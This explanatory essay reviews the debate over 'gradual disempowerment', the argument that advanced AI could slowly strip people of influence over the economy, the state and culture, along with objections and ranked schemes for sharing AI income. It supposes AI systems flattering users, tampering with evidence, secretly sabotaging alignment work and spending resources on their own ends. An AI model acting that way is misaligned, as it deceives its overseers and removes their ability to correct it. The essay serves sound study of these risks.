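Governments protect property and pay pensions partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that advanced AI would remove this need, and that people would then gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture. Eventually even presidents, chief executives and large shareholders would lose control, though some might keep their titles.

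The argument starts from two ways people influence large institutions. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions without trying, because an institution that depends on human work and thought can't survive if it neglects people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

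### What happens when institutions stop needing people

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does that work instead, companies gradually lose their reason to make what former workers want.

Falling wages might be a late warning. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified projection, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, derives a similar end point, at which a worker earns about the value of the computing power that could do her job.

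Coups are difficult because they require other people's cooperation. Governments also depend on people, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and keep them healthy. If most revenue came from AI companies, and machines did the policing and the paperwork, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. AI surveillance might also let it stop protests before they grew large enough to matter.

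The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on much of what people read could sustain such a belief without any healthy human believers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in training data. A few lines of prompting could later make Llama 3.1, another company's model, behave like Sydney. This is fairly weak evidence for a culture that doesn't need people, because Sydney spread through people who found it interesting enough to share.

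People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots. For example, journalists who let an assistant choose their angles might write three times as much as those who don't. They would win readers from the slower journalists, and if the assistant's priorities differed slightly from the journalists' own, the news would slowly come to reflect values that none of them chose.

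### Why one institution may not rescue another

Voters could ask the state to protect them from the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But this would move the problem from the economy to politics. Citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, so leverage would shift from citizens to the state. Companies could also spend their growing profits on influencing voters and officials, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

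At first, people might be rich and hardly notice that they were losing control. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than ever but have little influence within the states around them. In the paper's worse case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and ordinary people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

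The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho uses a darker precedent, the devastation of Indigenous cultures by colonialism. He describes a process that breaks down social ties and makes human productivity collapse. He thinks that without competition policy and changes to political institutions, there may be no AI boom, only greater inequality than any seen so far.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people can depend on AI without being disempowered. A hospital can't operate without electricity, for example, but the power company doesn't decide whom the hospital treats. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way of getting their influence back. So Kulveit and colleagues have to show that people will hand decisions to AI and also explain why nobody could reverse this later. Their explanation is mostly about competition.

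### Why owners and officials would lose control too

Suppose two freight companies let AI set their prices and choose their routes. Managers at one company review the decisions each morning. The other company's AI acts at once and takes the best contracts overnight. The first company's managers can stop reviewing, or they can keep losing customers until the company goes out of business. Either way, people make fewer of the decisions. Governments have a similar problem, since an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

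*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how firms combine people and machines, shows how AI could replace human workers either gradually or suddenly. If firms employ both people and machines, better AI can reduce the human share smoothly. If every firm is either all human or all machine, a small improvement in AI can wipe out the human firms at once, as soon as machine production becomes cheaper. But the model only covers who does the work, and a firm with no human workers can still have a human owner who gives it orders.

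*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption weakens them as forecasts. A war, a shortage of chips, or voters who had lost their jobs but still had political influence could interrupt the process. To keep humans in control, though, the interruption would have to last or happen while people could still run things without AI.

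### Whether the process would stop at a few powerful people

The main objection to the paper is that if AI obeys its owners, those owners stay in charge. Most people might lose their influence, but that would concentrate power rather than disempower everyone. Tom Davidson, who also analysed AI-enabled coups, argues this in his rough notes, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*.

Davidson points out that when human wages disappear, the income from machines still goes to somebody. If AI systems earn nothing, all of it goes to human owners. If they earn wages, companies can keep making more AI systems until those wages barely cover their running costs, or governments can tax the wages. People with money would still decide which films, news and companions to pay for, so AI wouldn't dominate culture merely by producing most of it.

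Davidson finds it hardest to see how the people at the top would lose power. A few dozen people might control the leading countries and AI companies. If their AI were truthful, it would warn them that they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reason to agree on a way to stop it. He guesses that all humans losing power while AI is reliably aligned is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

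An early reader of the paper made a similar case in a long forum comment, which named three conditions that would probably keep some people in charge:

- AI systems don't lie egregiously or tamper with the evidence about what they are doing.
- Society doesn't give them strong property rights before it is confident that they share human values.
- No war looks so threatening that leaders would risk humanity's survival to win it.

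If these hold, owners and politicians can see what their AI systems do and change them. The reader wanted a concrete story of how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and asked why no politician would win an election by complaining that people were starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods.

One of the paper's authors, speaking only for himself, replied that he agreed with much of this but could imagine serious disempowerment without any of the three conditions failing completely. Shareholders already know very little about what their companies do. A chief executive who notices that her company is doing harm to keep up with its rivals can stop her own company, but the rivals will carry on. He expected the second condition to fail first, in practice if not in law, because people would have strong incentives to let AI systems make decisions.

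The reader answered that shareholders profit from companies they barely understand. That is true, but it supports a claim about income better than one about control. Amazon and Google, for example, can profit from their shares in Anthropic, but those shares carry no votes.

The dispute is therefore about whether a few people can direct institutions run by AI without losing their place to rivals who don't direct theirs. The answer depends a good deal on how much human direction slows growth. Suppose firms that people direct produce 90% of output and grow by 20% a year, while firms that AI runs by itself produce the rest and grow by 30%. The firms without human direction catch up after about 27 years. If human direction slows growth by only one percentage point, to 29%, catching up takes more than 280 years.

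AI that reliably did what its owner wanted would reduce this burden, because the owner could state her goals once and stop checking. Davidson says he could compete by letting his AIs make as much money as possible without oversight, and he would still own what they made. But he would direct very little. If the allied grid operator asked at night for a copy of an unreleased model, his AI would answer before he woke up. He would be in control only if it answered as he would have, or if he could find out that it hadn't and change its instructions in time.

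Governments could also remove the advantage of firms run entirely by AI, perhaps by taxing them more heavily or requiring a person to approve large decisions. Rival countries would need to agree on such rules. Davidson expects an agreement to be fairly easy to reach, because only a few leaders would need to make it and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which would give them a reason not to cheat. But repeated dealings deter cheating only if the side that keeps its word is still strong enough to retaliate afterward. It might not be if a few months' advantage in AI were enough to disable its army.

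Davidson also set out the strongest case he could for the paper, in a scenario where about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the models for customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully aligned. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop offering AI that gives unwelcome warnings. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as the belief that an AI has as much right as anyone to spend resources on its own projects. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that put more than 99% of what they produce towards their own ends. Countries can't agree to stop, because none will let another's AI inspect its training data first.

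He found this story coherent but unlikely. Cultures often change radically because an older generation dies off, which may not happen if AI greatly lengthens lives. Companies could also have millions of AIs work on the remaining flaws in alignment. The AIs would either fix the flaws or secretly sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

Davidson's objection is strong if AI obeys its owners well and a handful of people own the best systems, but weaker if many companies and countries compete on roughly equal terms. The near tie between the leading AI companies in late 2026 makes it harder for any one chief executive to seize power, but also adds to the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

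### If elites keep power but stop needing people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect some people to stay in charge but lose their reasons for investing in everyone else. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. Drago and Laine think advanced AI will resemble oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because it takes immense wealth to develop, few people will control it, and whoever collects the income from it won't need a productive population.

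Rule by a permanent caste could also be a stage on the way to humans losing control altogether. Laine's earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, warned that a society ruled this way would be more prone to slow AI catastrophes, because its rulers would have less incentive to care about people.

The oil states are the best real evidence for the curse, but that evidence is mixed. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries that earn most of their income from oil while most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and pay for their citizens' schools and hospitals, though they give them little say in government. Both suggest that a state that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them but has less reason to obey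 them.

Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Good institutions may therefore survive the resource curse if they exist before the money arrives. The token-tax paper similarly argues that governments should start taxing AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But even oil states need people to staff their armies and ministries, so they can't show what a government would do if it needed nobody.

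Drago and Laine's remedies include making institutions more democratic and building AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. The second remedy could delay the replacement of workers, but it would be hard to sustain because a company that employed people with AI assistants would lose business once full automation became cheaper. Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless to try to steer technology so that production always needs human labour.

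### Whether voters could keep control

According to a common account of how democracy spread, industrialization brought workers together in cities and made more of them literate, and they could then stop production if the rich refused them the vote. If that is right, democracy may not last once strikes no longer disrupt production.

Trammell and Patel think human control could last. While it does, they expect redistribution to become easier, since governments would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. States collect taxes by force, so redistribution doesn't depend on the generosity of the rich. But that helps voters only as long as the people or machines applying the force obey elected officials.

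Trammell and Patel also argue that people can have power because production needs them or because they can do enough damage. AI might give many people the second kind of power, for example by helping them make biological weapons. A worker who threatened to release a virus unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year would be breaking the law, but they regard that obstacle as political rather than technological. They hope for a milder arrangement in which people could cause enough disruption to demand a say, but not a global catastrophe. They compare this to going to the gym, which people needed to do to stay fit once their work no longer gave them enough exercise.

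In Zvi Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Jan Kulveit replies that people's shares of capital and of useful capacity for violence will go to zero, that their threats will stop working, and that they will then lose control of the state. The first step assumes that humans as a group will stop owning capital, which Davidson disputes. The point about threats is stronger. The power to spread a virus would frighten a human ruler, but it would be of little use against institutions that AI ran for its own purposes, because machines don't catch diseases. A human ruler who feared a million possible attackers would also have a good reason to watch everyone, and AI would make that easy.

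States already support many people whose work has little market value, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, cite this to show that transfers to people who don't work could continue indefinitely. They compare it to how rich taxpayers enforce taxes on one another. If one evades his taxes, the others have in effect already organized against him, because their taxes fund the courts that make him pay.

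Support for the elderly is a poor test of whether states will support people they don't need, because the elderly vote, most of them used to work, and today's workers expect to grow old. Support for people with lifelong disabilities is better evidence, since many of them never had any economic leverage. But a large working population that the state still needs pays for both groups, and no state has yet supported nearly all its citizens without needing any of them.

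Voters might also have little time to adjust. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes predictions that advanced AI could raise economic growth to 20 or 30% a year and cause double-digit unemployment. At 30% a year, the economy would almost triple between one American presidential election and the next.

### How much control each form of redistribution would leave citizens

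Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz, who welcomed their paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, knows of no good proposal either. But many proposals exist for sharing the income from AI, and Trammell and Ho rank them by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces that income.

| Scheme | What citizens get | How they could influence an AI company |
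|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | They couldn't |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Elect politicians who tax and regulate it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from shares the state owns | Elect politicians who also vote the state's shares |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Vote those shares themselves |
| Universal basic capital with shut-off switches | Machines of their own that they can turn off | Turn them off |

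Philanthropy might work for a while if each owner of robots needed the others' cooperation and they all happened to expect donations from one another. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on this. A basic income depends on the government continuing to pay it and on companies staying within that government's jurisdiction. A sovereign fund would keep its dividends and votes even if the companies it held shares in moved abroad.

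Owning individual shares doesn't always give people more control than a state fund would. A fund with a fifth of a company's votes could bargain with the company's managers, whereas a hundred million small shareholders would struggle to agree. But the fund's managers would answer to a government that depended on the dividends. Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, argues that a similar dependence on companies has held Norway's government back from acting on climate change. He would tax AI companies for revenue and have public institutions build and run their own models. That would give voters some control over the public models but not over the private ones.

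Trammell and Ho give several reasons why a state might hand out capital rather than cash that people could use to buy shares themselves. People used to living on wages might save too little, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals. Widely held capital could also protect people who own none of it, much as the American founders thought widespread gun ownership would protect gun owners' neighbours from an oppressive state.

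In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (February 2026), Kulveit complains that most economic models of a world with AGI change a few numbers and leave the structure of society unchanged. This complaint applies to the first four schemes, because each needs a donor, a government or a company to keep honouring a payment or a vote. The shut-off switch is meant to work even if these parties stop doing so. Trammell and Ho admit that it might sound cartoonish and that a badly designed one would be immensely risky. They include it mainly to show how far the idea of control could go.

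Even an off switch would give people less leverage in a fast-growing economy. Suppose a tenth of citizens turned off their machines in protest, and output fell by a tenth. The remaining machines would take about three and a half years to make up the loss if the economy grew by 3% a year, but only about eight weeks if it doubled every year, and in that case the new machines would belong to people who hadn't joined the protest. To do lasting harm, the protesters would need to be a large majority, or to own something hard to replace quickly, such as power stations.
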